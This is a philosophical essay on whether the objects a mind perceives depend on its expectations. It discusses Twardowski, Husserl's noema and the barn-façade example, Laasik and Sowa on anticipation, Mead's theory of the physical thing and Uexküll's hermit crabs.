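# Intentionality and Perceived Objects: Does What a Mind Takes as an Object Depend on Its Expectations?

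## What does it mean to say that a perceived object depends on the observer?

Intentionality is the property of a mental state of being about, or directed at, something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, a fear of dogs is about dogs, and the visual experience of a woman who sees a cup on a saucer is about the cup. The word has no special connection to intending to do something. It comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow that can send its arrow at different targets.

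Some philosophers and psychologists think that the mind helps determine what its objects are. When Mira sees a cup on the breakfast table, they would say that what she sees as one thing depends partly on what she is doing there and what she expects to see or feel next. The opposing view is that the cup, with its edges and handle, was there before she came down to breakfast, and she could at most notice it. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because "the perceived object depends on the observer" has several meanings, and at least one of them is close to trivial.

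### Act, content and object

Philosophers call Mira's seeing the cup the act, an event that starts when she looks and stops when she turns away. The object is the cup, which was in a cupboard overnight when nobody was looking at it. The content is how her experience presents the cup, for example as white, as a cup, or as within reach. If she stands up and looks down into the cup, the content changes but the object stays the same.

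The Polish philosopher Kazimierz Twardowski worked out this distinction in 1894. In one of his examples, a thought of the Roman town of Juvavum and a thought of the birthplace of Mozart are both about Salzburg, though a person could have either thought without knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski* compares the two thoughts to two arrows pointing at one thing. The object is what an arrow points at, and the content is whatever in the arrow makes it point there. For Twardowski, the content lasts only as long as the mental act, while the object is generally independent of that act.

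Twardowski was repairing a theory of his teacher, Franz Brentano, who in 1874 had made "intentional inexistence" the mark of everything mental. According to Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, Brentano meant existence *in* the mental act, though readers often mistakenly take the phrase to mean that we can think about things that do not exist, such as unicorns. Brentano held at the time that colours, sounds and shapes are only appearances, signs of a reality that science never reaches. Every mental act therefore had an appearance inside it as its object, and unicorns posed no special problem. By 1911 he had come to hold that the objects of thought are things, and he saw that they need not exist, although the thinker must.

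If aboutness is a relation like any other, it is odd that an experience can be about something that doesn't exist. A cup can stand on a saucer only if both exist, but Mira can hallucinate a cup. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, give the examples of a hallucinated bottle of beer and a hallucinated octopus wrapped around one's arm. Neither object exists, yet the experiences differ, so the difference can't come from two existing things. It has to lie in how things seem to the person, which is the content of the experience. Bourget and Mendelovici are wary of assuming at the outset that content and object are separate ingredients of a mental state, since introspection doesn't reveal such a division. Their caution is fair, but here we only need to distinguish what Mira's experience is about from how it presents that thing.

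An intentional object is what a mental state is about, whether or not it exists. Philosophers disagree over whether this commits anyone to accepting that there are non-existent things, and most in the analytic tradition think it does not. Edmund Husserl, another student of Brentano's, who later made expectation central to his analysis of perception, held that when the thing does not exist, the mental act has a content but no object. The definition is neutral between these views.

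It does explain the near-trivial reading. Without Mira's hallucination there would be no hallucinated cup, so *that* object depends on her entirely. This doesn't show that the porcelain cup depends on her too. The two claims are easy to confuse because "object" can be used broadly or narrowly. Bertrand Russell, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, used "entity" for a man, a moment, a number, a chimera or anything else one can mention. People who study perception usually want a narrower meaning. *Objects for multisensory perception* describes perceptual objects as wholes with perceptible parts that hold together as a unit. The cup on the table is an object in both senses, and it is also a material body.

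### Where the cup ends

Individuation is what makes something one thing, distinct from its surroundings and the same over time. At a given moment, it concerns where the thing's boundaries lie. The handle is part of the cup, but the saucer isn't, even though the cup touches it, and presumably the coffee isn't either. Over time, individuation concerns whether something is still the same thing. The cup survives being washed, and most people would say it survives losing its handle and having it glued back on. If a waiter replaces the cup with one that looks exactly the same while Mira reads the paper, she is looking at a different cup without knowing it.

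The swapped cup shows a second ambiguity. What makes this the same cup as before is a different question from what leads Mira to treat it as the same cup. She has just got it wrong, which would be impossible if treating it as the same were enough to make it the same. Perception can also fail at a single moment. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* gives the example of a moth camouflaged on bark. Light from the moth reaches the eye, so on some causal theories of perception the viewer sees it, but a child playing hide-and-seek could not honestly call out "I see you". The moth has boundaries even though the viewer has failed to single it out. The same failure can occur with a white cup on a white saucer in bad light.

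### Screwdrivers, paperweights and cups

John Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, distinguishes an object's intrinsic features from its observer-relative features, which exist only in relation to the attitudes of observers and users. An object made partly of wood and partly of metal has its mass and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. A stone's being a paperweight is observer-relative in the same way, though its being a stone is not. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, replaces "intrinsic" with "observer-independent".

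Searle's rough test is whether the feature could exist if there had never been any conscious beings. The mass and shape of Mira's cup pass, even though a potter made it, because a volcano could have produced a lump with exactly the same mass and shape. The potter caused the cup to exist, but its mass does not consist in anybody's attitude. Searle exempts attitudes themselves from the test. They could not exist without conscious beings, but they are still observer-independent, because Mira takes the thing for a cup whether or not anyone else thinks she does.

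A feature can depend on observers without being a matter of opinion. Anyone can check that a particular object is a screwdriver, and a person who denies it is mistaken. Searle points out that such features add no material object to the world. They make more things true of an object that is already there.

It is harder than Searle's example suggests to say how users' attitudes make something a screwdriver. Someone may turn a screw with a coin, but it is still a coin. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, argues that Searle, who mentions the coin in a footnote, has no good account of what the coin lacks. One could appeal to the designers' intentions, but then one must explain why these matter more than the users'. Something similar seems to me to hold for perception. If Mira keeps pencils in the cup, it remains a cup, and if she comes down half asleep expecting a flowerpot and sees one,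 the cup does not become a flowerpot.

 

Whether something is a cup depends on observers in the sense that the attitudes of its makers and users in general make it a cup. Those attitudes need not include the expectations of the person looking at it.

Colour gives another reason to distinguish dependence on observers from dependence on their expectations. Searle leaves open whether colours are observer-relative. Surfaces scatter light whether or not anyone sees them, but perhaps calling the cup white makes sense only relative to the experiences that the light causes. If so, its whiteness depends on eyes and nervous systems, but it might not depend on anyone's expectations.

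### Four claims about the cup

With these distinctions in hand, the idea that perceived objects depend on the perceiver comes apart into four claims.

1. The selection claim: which portion of the world a mind treats as one thing depends on its expectations and purposes.
2. The content claim: what a mind takes a thing to be depends on its expectations.
3. The reference claim: which thing a perception is about depends on the perceiver's expectations.
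4. The existence claim: whether there is such a thing at all depends on observers.

Each could be true and the next one false. Suppose Mira treats cup and saucer as a single load when she means to clear the table, and as two things when she wants a drink. Her purposes then affect selection. It might still be that whichever unit she picks looks white, round and breakable to her no matter what she expected, in which case the content claim is false. (The separation isn't perfect, since treating something as one thing is already a thin way of taking it to be something. The content claim concerns the rest: its colour, its shape, its kind.)

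Now suppose the thing on the saucer is a sugar bowl, and Mira, expecting coffee, sees it as a cup. Her expectation has shaped the content of her experience, but the experience may still be about the sugar bowl. Otherwise, she could hardly be mistaken about the bowl. The American philosopher Fred Dretske defended a notion of seeing that fits this case. As *The Resistance of the Given* (2023) reports it, seeing a thing never logically entails believing any particular proposition about it.

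Suppose two matching cups slide behind a cereal box and out again. Mira's expectations about their paths may determine which cup she keeps following as "that one". If so, the reference claim is true of her, but there were two cups behind the box whatever she expected.

The claims also need different evidence. An experimenter can test selection by keeping a scene fixed, changing people's goals or expectations, and measuring what they respond to as a unit. Testing the content claim requires a similar experiment on how things look, but this is harder because people who expect a cup may *say* "cup" without seeing anything differently.

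In *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*, Quilty-Dunn and Green begin with a chameleon that turns from bright to dull green while the viewer goes on seeing one animal. They conclude that perception involves both referring to an individual and attributing properties to it. Mira can see the sugar bowl while getting its kind wrong, but this doesn't show that her expectations play no part in reference. Quilty-Dunn and Green stress that an attributed property can guide reference even when the attribution is false, much as a wrong description can lead someone to the right house. A property guides reference if the processes that select an object, or track it as it moves, use that property. Selection and tracking may also work differently, so expectations could matter for tracking the cup but not for finding it.

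Everyone can grant Searle that being a cup is observer-relative. The more contentious existence claim is that without observers there would be no single thing there, cup or otherwise, only particles. Searle's own view counts against this claim, since he takes causal relations to set the boundaries of physical systems. When someone pulls the cup's handle, for example, the bowl moves with it and the saucer stays behind. An opponent can accept this physics and still ask why parts that stick together should count as one thing. That question is metaphysical, so no experiment on perceivers will settle the existence claim.

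### Three meanings of "expectation"

Three of the four claims mention expectations, and writers use the word for at least three things. The most familiar is a conscious forecast. Mira thinks the coffee will be hot, could say so, and is surprised if it isn't. The second is bodily readiness. As she reaches for the cup, her fingers open to about the width of the handle and her arm prepares to lift a full cup. If the cup is empty, it flies up, and she may discover only then that she was ready for something heavier. The third is a prediction made by an unconscious process. Some mechanism in her brain computes what signals should arrive next from her eyes or hand, and registers the difference when others arrive.

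These kinds of expectation can conflict. Mira may know that a cup painted on a wall is flat and still see it as bulging towards her. She forecasts that her hand will meet a flat surface, while her visual system, on one account, goes on predicting depth. An experiment that changes only what people are told therefore tests the role of forecasts, and a null result would not rule out a role for the other two kinds.

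Some philosophers would deny that unconscious expectations are expectations at all. Searle thinks it is incoherent to say that people unconsciously follow rules that could never become conscious. He instead explains much skilled behaviour by the Background, a set of nonconscious capacities that do not represent anything. Bodily readiness fits fairly well among these capacities. Searle also considers computation observer-relative, which has consequences for artificial minds. A defender of unconscious prediction can reply that the mechanism affects how the cup looks, whatever we call its output. That reply seems good enough for the claims about selection and content.

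It is less satisfactory for anyone who hopes to explain intentionality itself through expectations. Mira's forecast that the handle will be warm is already about the handle, so it can't explain how she first came to perceive the handle as an object. Unconscious predictions raise the same worry if they are about cups and handles. To avoid this circularity, an explanation has to start from something that isn't already about such objects, such as a readiness of the hand or a prediction of the next signal, and show how it leads to perceiving a cup.

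## How do expectations enter into seeing a single thing?

Edmund Husserl (1859–1938) founded phenomenology, the study of experience as the person having it lives through it. He gave the most detailed account of how expectation could be part of seeing one thing. He began with the fact that a person looking at a house sees one side of it and has to walk to see another. Yet when people standing at the front say "This house has been empty for years", they mean the house and not its front, as Sowa points out in *Episodic and Non-Episodic Intentionality*. In *Self-giving in perception* (2001), a lecture from the 1920s, Husserl called perception "a constant pretension" to accomplish something that by its nature it can't.

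On Husserl's view, seeing a tomato is a single act, and the sensation is not a separate seeing of anything. McIntyre and Smith (1989), in *Theory of Intentionality*, contrast this with the view of Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore, who thought that seeing a tomato consists of sensing something red and then judging that a tomato is causing the sensation. One reason to side with Husserl, rather than say that we see the front of a thing and infer the rest, is that the front of a house already looks like a front. A front must have more of the thing behind it, so whoever sees it as a front already takes the house to have parts she doesn't see. An opponent can reply that we see only a coloured expanse and judge it to be a front. That is possible, though hardly anyone looking at a house notices the coloured expanse first.

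Husserl's method limits what his account can establish. He set aside the question of whether the things we experience exist in order to describe the experience itself. When he asks how a barn comes to be one object for someone, he is asking what makes her experience an experience of one thing, not what holds the barn together.

### What a perception contains

In *Ideas* (1913), Husserl called the content of a mental act its noema. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Edmund Husserl* distinguishes three parts of the noema and illustrates them with a red barn in a field. Suppose Mira stops her car in front of this barn.

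Mira's experience has a descriptive sense, which is how the thing appears to her, as red and as a barn, or perhaps only as a structure of some sort. It also includes what Husserl called the "X", her sense that there is one thing that has these features and is more than any single view of it. Her experience also has a horizon, the further features and views that her present perception leaves open within limits. The barn must have a back, and the back must have some colour, perhaps red or grey. She also has a sense of how to find out, by walking round and looking.

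McIntyre and Smith write out the content of a perceptual experience in a form close to a logician's. Someone who sees an apple tree in flower sees "this object x" as an apple tree, as being in flower, and as "…", where the dots stand for further properties left unspecified. Husserl thought this "and so forth" was essential to seeing anything as a material thing, because part of seeing it that way is taking it to have more properties than are now in view.

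What can go in place of the dots depends on what the perceiver believes. Experience has taught most people that apple trees bear only apples, so a person who sees one does not treat oranges on the hidden branches as an open possibility. If she sees two legs of a writing desk, two more are a real possibility for her, while ten legs are only logically possible. Some of these beliefs are very specific. Someone who saw a nest in the tree a moment ago still takes the tree to have a nest when the branch is out of sight. McIntyre and Smith stress that a person need not be conscious of these expectations as she looks.

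If this is right, the content claim is true of the hidden parts of things almost by definition. Two people with different beliefs about barns will see the same barn with different horizons. It is less clear that expectations also affect how we see the parts in plain view. Husserl held that sensation limits what a person can take herself to be seeing, so expecting to see something in the field isn't enough to make Mira see it.

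The X bears on the reference claim, but Husserl never explained how it attaches to a particular thing. McIntyre and Smith propose that it works like the word "this", picking out whatever is suitably placed before the perceiver without describing it. A description such as "the author of *Waverley*" instead picks out whoever wrote the novels. Their example of the Tweedle twins makes the proposal attractive. If one twin approaches me and I can't tell whether he is Dum or Dee, everything I expect of him would fit his brother equally well, but I see only the one approaching me.

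The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* describes the X differently, as what unifies the horizon over time. As a first approximation, two of a person's experiences share an X if and only if she believes they represent the same object. The two accounts differ when the waiter swaps Mira's cup while she reads the paper. She believes she is seeing the same cup, so by the encyclopedia's test her experiences before and after the swap share an X. But a "this" would pick out one cup before the swap and another after it. Her expectations may therefore determine what she counts as one lasting thing without determining which thing is in front of her.

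### Walking round the barn

Mira gets out of the car and walks to her left. From the road she saw the front of the barn and took the side wall for granted. Husserl would call her experience of the front full and her experience of the side empty. When the side comes into view, with the planks and sloping roofline she expected, the empty experience becomes full, which Husserl called fulfilment. She also takes what she sees now and what she saw from the road to be the same barn. Husserl called this joining of successive views a "synthesis of identity", and he used it to explain how we perceive one thing through many views. So far, nobody would doubt that she is still perceiving the same object.

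Further along, Mira notices a small patch of new wood. She probably had no view about whether the wall would be uniform. Kristjan Laasik, who has developed Husserl's ideas in a series of papers, discusses a similar case in *Are There Irrational Perceptual Experiences?* (2024), where a person turns a red apple round and finds a brown spot. If her expectations were vague enough, the spot neither fulfils nor disappoints them. It is what Husserl called a closer determination, and she now expects to see it again when she turns the apple back. Laasik allows that she may be unable to say whether the spot conflicts with what she expected, since she may not know how definite her expectations were. She still sees the same apple, just as Mira still sees the same barn.

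The walk takes time, and Husserl thought that even its shortest stretch includes some past and some future. Retention, in his terms, is the way a just-past phase of experience stays with us as just past, without our having to recall it. Protention is openness to what is about to come. Laasik, in *Perceptual Confidence*, uses three successive views of a tennis ball. The middle view retains the first and projects the third. In reverse order, the same views could bring disappointment or confusion, because the middle view projected the third, not the first. Laasik concludes that it is more helpful to treat the views as phases of one experience than as three experiences of one ball. A brief interruption, such as something passing in front of the ball, need not end the experience if it makes sense to the perceiver.

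At the corner Mira sees only some struts behind the front. Somebody put up a wooden façade with short side walls to attract tourists. She expected a back wall and an interior, and Husserl called the failure of such expectations disappointment.

Laasik argues that in typical cases disappointment is abrupt. One glimpse round the corner overrides several minutes in front of the barn. Call the views Mira has had so far E, her experience of the thing as a barn V, and the glimpse E*. In Laasik's notation, E* → ¬(E → V), meaning that given the glimpse, the earlier views no longer support V. Ordinary counter-evidence would leave that support in place and outweigh it. The earlier views had counted as views of a barn only as the start of a series that would continue in a barn-like way. Husserl described the change as retroactive. Someone who turns a red ball and finds it green and dented behind now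 takes it to have been green and dented behind when she first saw it. In the same way, Mira now takes what she saw from the road to have been the front of a façade all along.

She is still perceiving the same object. She would naturally say "It's only a façade", and she would be right to use "it" for the thing she saw from the road, since the boards now within her reach are the ones that looked red from the car. But she now takes it to be a different kind of thing and to extend less far. From the road she treated a volume the size of a barn as one thing, when there was only a thin wall. Her expectation of a back had helped to set the thing's boundary on the side she couldn't see, which modestly supports the selection claim.

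### How much surprise can an object survive?

Smith and McIntyre (1982) sorted the ways a perception may turn out into three grades, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to the barn. Motivated possibilities are compatible with the thing being what the viewer takes it to be. They can conflict with each other, since a barn may be wood or aluminium, and grey or red at the back. Possibilities of the second grade, such as the barn being a façade, are consistent with the viewer's experience but not motivated by it. Those of the third grade are neither motivated by it nor consistent with it. The encyclopedia's examples are that the "barn" is a complicated video image, or an unknown form of life that looks exactly like a barn when resting.

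The middle grade is a little unstable. If Mira sees the thing *as a barn*, its being a façade contradicts what she sees, and McIntyre and Smith say in their later paper that whatever belongs to a thing's horizon must be compatible with the content of the experience. The façade is compatible only with a less specific experience, such as seeing a red structure with doors. A possibility's grade also depends on what the viewer has heard. If a friend had told Mira that the county puts up façades for tourists, the façade would have been a motivated possibility from the start.

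Husserl said that in extreme cases the perception "explodes". The encyclopedia uses the word only for discoveries that completely cancel the object's earlier identity. On this account, it then becomes unclear whether the viewer was really thinking about the thing before her, even if she was referring to it in some minimal sense. McIntyre and Smith apply the word to a less extreme case, a tree that turns out to be a stage prop, and say that the viewer sees the same object throughout.

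Their verdict seems right about the stage prop, and it extends to stranger cases. If the barn got up and walked away, Mira could still say "That thing I took for a barn is alive", and it would be clear which thing she meant. The video image is harder. If a large screen is standing in the field, perhaps she was looking at the screen. If a device is projecting light into her eyes, there was nothing in the field for her to be wrong about. Yet she might be equally astonished in both cases. Whether she still has an object to refer to seems to depend on whether she was looking at something out there all along, and has little to do with how many of her expectations failed.

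In *Perceptual Confidence*, Laasik quotes at length another of Husserl's examples, in which a person sees a figure that could be a man or a mannequin. The same visual data support both interpretations, and each brings its own expectations, for instance about whether the figure will move. The figure looks like a man for a while, then like a mannequin, and the other interpretation remains in the background. Husserl compared this to a doubling of perception but denied that there are really two perceptions, because they share a common core. So what a person sees the figure *as* can switch back and forth with her expectations while she looks at the same figure. This is good evidence for the content claim, but it does not support the reference claim.

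### Is the noema a sense or the barn itself?

Husserl's readers disagree about what a noema is, and therefore about how these expectations relate to the barn. Dagfinn Føllesdal, a Norwegian philosopher, understands the noema as a sense, roughly as the logician Gottlob Frege used that word. Twardowski's two ways of thinking of Salzburg would differ in sense but refer to the same town. Similarly, Mira's experience is directed at the barn through a sense, which is an abstract entity and not part of the barn. McIntyre and Smith agree, citing Husserl's remark that a tree can burn but the sense of a perceived tree cannot. On this reading, expectations help make up or fill out the sense. If they change, Mira experiences the barn differently, but this does not change the barn.

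John Drummond holds that the noema is the thing itself as someone perceives it from a particular perspective, not something between the experience and the thing. On this reading, the horizon belongs to the barn as Mira sees it, so in a sense the object changes at the corner of the building, from a barn with an interior to a wall. This reading offers more material for arguing that perceivers shape their objects.

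The role of expectations is still small. Drummond, as quoted by Sowa, writes that the horizon contributes to "the concrete sense the object has for us", and the words "for us" are important. The barn as seen from the road is not a second barn. When Mira's expectations change, the barn changes only in the way that a stranger on a train changes when she learns the stranger's name.

The reading in terms of sense may still lead to the reference claim. Senses are supposed to determine what we refer to, so if expectations are part of the sense, they might determine which object Mira sees. But in an objection to one of Husserl's theories, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people who each think "I am here" have thoughts with the same type of content about different people and places. Likewise, two drivers who stop in front of two matching barns could have exactly the same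 expectations, and each would see the barn in front of her. Something besides expectation has to account for the difference, whether it is a "this" or the barn's effect on the driver's eyes.

A passage in *Ideas* might seem to favour even the existence claim, but it does not make the object depend on what any actual perceiver expects. Husserl imagined someone having every possible correct experience of a thing, from all sides and in all conditions, with each experience fitting the rest. No one could complete such a series, so he called it an "Idea" in Kant's sense, an ideal we can approach but never reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to mean that, phenomenologically speaking, to be an object is to be what a complete and consistent system of this kind is about. Mira confidently expected the façade to have an interior, but the complete series of experiences of it would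 not include one.

Husserl also said that experience "constitutes" its objects. McIntyre and Smith insist he meant that experience gives objects their meaning, not that it creates them. They point out that he rejected the idealism of George Berkeley, for whom things exist only if someone experiences them. They add that we experience physical things as having more to them than we will ever see, so the fact that we can't see everything about them is no reason to doubt that they are real. Other interpreters read Husserl as more of an idealist, and the matter is hard to settle from his texts because he habitually set questions of existence aside.

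His description of perception is compatible with a firmly realist theory. *Anticipation and Illusion* (2026) combines it with naïve realism, the view that perceivers stand in a direct relation to things that exist independently of the mind, with no representation in between. Naïve realists find illusions hard to explain, since a white wall under red light is really there and yet looks different from how it is. The paper proposes that perceivers are directly acquainted with how the wall looks from where they stand, and that they also anticipate how it would look from elsewhere or in other light. An illusion arises when the wall's present look conflicts with those anticipations.

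This proposal seems to fit noticed illusions better than unnoticed ones. A driver who passes the façade at fifty miles an hour and never learns what it is may experience no conflict, but she has still misperceived it. A defender could say that her anticipations would have failed if she had stopped, and perhaps that is enough for an illusion. Whether or not the proposal succeeds as a theory of illusion, it is coherent, because anticipation can be essential to perceiving a barn even if the barn does not depend on anyone's mind.

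### Does anyone anticipate the back?

So far we have assumed that Mira, at the front of the barn, somehow anticipates its back. Husserl called her directedness towards the hidden parts an "empty intention". Sowa gives three reasons for thinking this notion is a misconception.

One reason is that anticipation is of the future, but Mira takes the barn to have a back now, though she may anticipate *seeing* it. Sowa also observes that she takes a feature of the barn to be there, such as the colour of its back wall, and not a view of the barn from another spot in the field. The remaining reason is that Sowa finds no act of emptily intending when he reflects on the experience. A person looking at the closed door of her own wardrobe doesn't usually picture the clothes inside or describe them to herself, so it is unclear what emptily intending them consists in. Yet the act is supposed to make a quite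 specific contribution, since this is her wardrobe with her clothes in it.

His alternative is that she simply knows what is inside. Knowledge is not an event in the stream of consciousness, since she knows what is in her wardrobe even when she is asleep. When she looks at the door, this standing knowledge affects what she sees the thing as without itself appearing in her experience, which explains why her experience of the inside is "empty". With a stranger's wardrobe, she relies on a rougher knowledge of what wardrobes are like. Sowa adds that much of our knowledge comes from other people, and that we accept it in good faith. Many people who see a barn as having a hayloft, for example, have presumably never been up in one.

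Sowa thinks that Husserl had what he needed for this view by the early 1920s but never quite freed himself from the older vocabulary. This reading is only partly convincing. In a passage Sowa quotes from the posthumous *Experience and Judgment*, Husserl says that seeing an object awakens "protentional expectations" about its unseen back. He seems to have believed in both the standing knowledge and the expectations. In *Supplementary texts* (2001), also from the lectures of the 1920s, he wrote that a perceptual object is inconceivable without open possibilities, since it "moves into an open future".

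In *Are There Irrational Perceptual Experiences?*, Laasik says that our experience of the back of an apple is due *entirely* to perceptual anticipations. He states these anticipations as conditionals about the future. For example, if I pick up the old tennis ball in the grass and turn it round, I will see a discoloured patch. On this view, the content of a perception consists of its fulfilment conditions, or what would have to happen for its empty parts to become full. Philosophers more often describe content in terms of accuracy conditions, or how the world would have to be for the perception to be correct.

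Laasik asks readers there to accept, if only for the sake of argument, that they visually experience the whole apple. He does not argue that the Husserlian view is true. But his discussion does partly answer Sowa's point about time. He agrees that anticipations concern the future while perception presents the object as it is now. So a failed anticipation need not mean that the perception was wrong, since the thing may have changed in the meantime. For example, someone could have pulled down the rest of the barn while Mira was walking. Anticipating a future view is thus different from taking something to be present. It could still be how we take it to be present, much as we may regard a lump of sugar as soluble by expecting it to dissolve if we put it in tea.

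The two accounts seem to make different predictions about what happens when Mira goes back to the road, now knowing that the thing is a façade. If standing knowledge determines how it looks, it ought to look like a façade. If it looks as deep and solid as before, her knowledge of this particular thing does not determine how it looks. Knowledge makes no difference in the comparable case of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have measured them. Laasik imagines a version with solid objects that can be placed side by side. They look equal when together and unequal again once apart. He calls such an experience "marooned" because it persists when other experiences have cut off its support.

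Suppose the façade does look solid from the road. Sowa could reply that Mira's general knowledge of barns still affects what she sees, but he would have to explain why it outweighs what she has just learned about this one. Laasik would also have difficulty, because Mira no longer anticipates an interior in the ordinary sense. The anticipations that make the façade look solid would have to be ones that her knowledge doesn't affect. They would then be less like anything she could discover by reflecting on her experience and more like the predictions of an unconscious process, which some researchers now describe mathematically. Husserl's method is poorly suited to finding out whether such anticipations exist.

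The disagreement may be smaller than Sowa implies by speaking of a misconception. Knowledge has to be acquired and ready for use, but he says it shapes what a thing is for us only while we are perceiving. At that moment, the knowledge could take the form of an anticipation. Mira's knowledge of barns would then explain why she expects planks and not brick, and her expectation would explain why the missing wall startles her at the corner even though she had been thinking about lunch.

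Standing knowledge of barns can't explain how Mira first came to perceive such things, and neither could a forecast about a cup's handle. The appeal to anticipation has an advantage here, because it can start from sensations that aren't yet about a barn or any other object. *Recalcitrant Emotions* (Laasik, 2020) summarises Husserl's account of how we come to see a stable shape. The account starts from two series of sensations, one visual and the other from the perceiver's own movement. As the two vary together, the perceiver comes to anticipate how the visual series will continue when she moves, and her experience comes to present an object with a constant shape. Laasik warns, though, that each new level of experience may bring in a kind of meaning that can't be expressed in terms of the level below. If so, regular connections between movement and sensation could be necessary for seeing a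 barn without being enough to explain it.

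## Does what we could do with a thing make it an object for us?

In Husserl's account, a perceiver walks around things to see more of them but seldom handles or uses them. Other thinkers started from the fact that people and animals mostly deal with things they can use or need to avoid. On their view, part of a scene becomes an object for someone more because of what she could do with it than because of how she expects it to look next.

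The American psychologist William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that things are "special groups of sensible qualities, which happen practically or aesthetically to interest us". We name these groups and treat them as independent. James thought that, apart from his interest, a wreath of dust on a windy day is as much an individual thing as his own body. He compared the mind to a sculptor who extracts one statue from a block of stone that already contained a thousand others.

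This is a strong form of the selection claim, in which what we select depends on our interests. James's examples don't always support it. He imagined four men touring Europe, one of whom comes home remembering costumes and colours while another remembers distances and prices. The men noticed different things, but they may still have divided the scenery into the same objects. The dust is also a doubtful example, because it scatters in a moment, while James's body holds together whether or not it interests him.

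Interest also doesn't explain why we take some interesting qualities, but not others, to be *things*. Someone who smells gas in the kitchen is very interested in the smell, but she doesn't take it to be something with edges and a back. An obvious difference between the smell and a kettle is that she could pick up the kettle.

### Mead and the promise of contact

George Herbert Mead (1863–1931), an American pragmatist philosopher, based a theory of objects on this difference. The theory is scattered across essays that he never finished for publication. After his death, his students assembled four books from his manuscripts and from notes of his lectures, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*.

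In *Stages in the Act*, Mead divides an action into impulse, perception, manipulation and consummation. Suppose Mira is hungry and there is an apple across the room. Her hunger makes her sensitive to the apple, and she sees it, takes hold of it and eats it. Mead thought that the apple becomes a physical thing for her at the third stage, when she has it in her hand and could still do something else with it. He thought apes handle things mostly as a step towards eating or fleeing, while people pause at this stage.

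While the apple is out of reach, Mira has yet to feel it in her hand. Mead says in *Perspective Theory of Perception* that a percept "is there as a promise", and is true if it fulfils the promise. Macbeth's percept of a dagger was false because he could not grasp the handle when he tried. But Mira already sees the apple as solid before she touches it, and Mead wanted to know how this is possible.

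In *Perspective Theory of Objects*, Mead explains the solidity of an apple she has yet to reach by what he calls terminal attitudes, the beginnings of the response she will make when she gets there. Seeing the apple already prepares her grip, and the prepared grip controls her approach. In the same way, a carpenter is ready to grasp a hammer before his hand reaches it, and what he means to do with it affects the side from which he reaches. Mead rejects the more natural answer, that she remembers how apples feel and adds the memory to what she sees. He argues that a remembered feel belongs to the past and can't make the apple solid in the present, whereas her readiness to grip it is present before she touches it.

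However, Mira's readiness to grip is in her hand, while she sees the solidity in the apple. Mead's explanation, in *The Physical Thing*, begins with someone pressing one hand against the other. Each hand pushes and resists, and she feels both sides. When she presses a table, she feels the same resistance without the effort of the second hand. Resistance is therefore a quality that people share with the things they touch, unlike colour. When Mira squeezes a red apple, she resists it as it resists her, but she does not turn red by looking at it. When she sees the apple from across the room, her nervous system prepares both the squeeze and the apple's counter-pressure. Mead calls this taking the attitude of the thing.

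He thought this is how a thing comes to have an "inside" for us. Cutting the apple in half doesn't reveal an inside in his sense, because it only exposes two more surfaces. He also denied that Mira projects her own effort into the apple. The resistance is in the apple as much as the effort is in her hand, though it appears only when something pushes on the apple.

Mead had no measurements to support this account of the nervous system. But his proposal avoids the circularity that threatens explanations based on forecasts or standing knowledge, because a tendency to close the hand is not in itself about apples.

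Mead's best example is a book on a distant table. Seeing it arouses many responses at once, such as grasping it, opening it, rubbing the cover or tearing out the pages. One response, picking it up, inhibits the others. These still affect how the hand closes, and Mead says that together they make up what the book is for the person reaching for it. If seeing the book only made her move towards it, she would have an urge but no object. On this account, the book is one thing for her because a single act organises everything she might do with it. A supposed quality that cannot fit into any such act is an illusion, like the wetness of the shimmer over desert sand.

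The same idea lies behind Mead's remark about a chair across the room. In seeing it as something that would bear her weight, he says, the organism "is inviting itself to sit down". The invitation comes from the sitter's own body, which the sight of the chair has stirred up. In the same essay, he claims that "nothing can be an object in experience unless action is directed toward it". The words "in experience" keep this from being a claim about whether the chair exists. (Mead does make such a claim a few pages later, where he says that a world without organisms would contain no objects except physical particles.)

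This is attractive as a theory of content because it explains how something can look solid or heavy to a person who is only looking at it. It explains selection less well. Mead imagines someone who has a nail to drive and no hammer, and who looks from a stone to the heel of a boot to an iron bar. The heel supports Mead's view because it is usually just part of a boot, and the need to hit something makes it stand out. But the stone and the bar were presumably separate things for this person before he needed a hammer.

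Mead's view is also hard to test. Many people see a chair without feeling any inclination to sit. Mead can reply that they are inhibiting the response, and he has to, because he thinks inhibited responses make the chair what it is for them. But if acting and not acting are both signs of the response, people's behavior will not show whether it was there. A test would have to find the preparation to sit in the body or the brain.

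### A crab, a ladder and a hammer

*On the Subject of Objects* (Susi and Ziemke, 2005) compares several views that, like Mead's, connect objects with use. Later writers often lump these views together under the label "affordance". The earliest is from Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), a German biologist who held that each animal lives in its own subjective world, or *Umwelt*. Uexküll held that a thing is neutral until an animal interacts with it and so gives it a functional tone. A stone in the road has a tone of support for someone walking on it, and acquires a throwing tone when he picks it up to drive off an angry dog.

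Uexküll's main evidence comes from hermit crabs, which live in empty shells and carry sea anemones on them for protection. When a crab that has lost its anemones meets a new one, the crab plants the anemone on its shell. If the crab has lost its shell as well, it tries to crawl into the anemone. A crab that has its shell and its anemones but has gone without food starts to eat the anemone. Uexküll concluded that the anemone has a tone of defence, of dwelling or of food, depending on the crab's mood.

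The crab's behaviour supports a version of the content claim in which needs replace expectations. It doesn't support the selection claim, because the crab deals with the whole anemone as a unit in all three conditions. Uexküll went much further and held that all of an object's properties are cues that the subject has imprinted on it. His own example is a problem for this view, because the crab without a shell fails to get into the anemone. The anemone is the wrong shape to live in, and that shape doesn't depend on the crab's mood.

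Uexküll's story about a ladder bears more directly on selection. A man who had never seen a ladder was asked to climb one and said he saw only rods and holes. After someone showed him how to climb it, he saw a ladder. Learning what to do seems to have made him see one object instead of several. But this is an anecdote about what a man said, and he may have seen a single wooden frame from the start and just not known what it was for.

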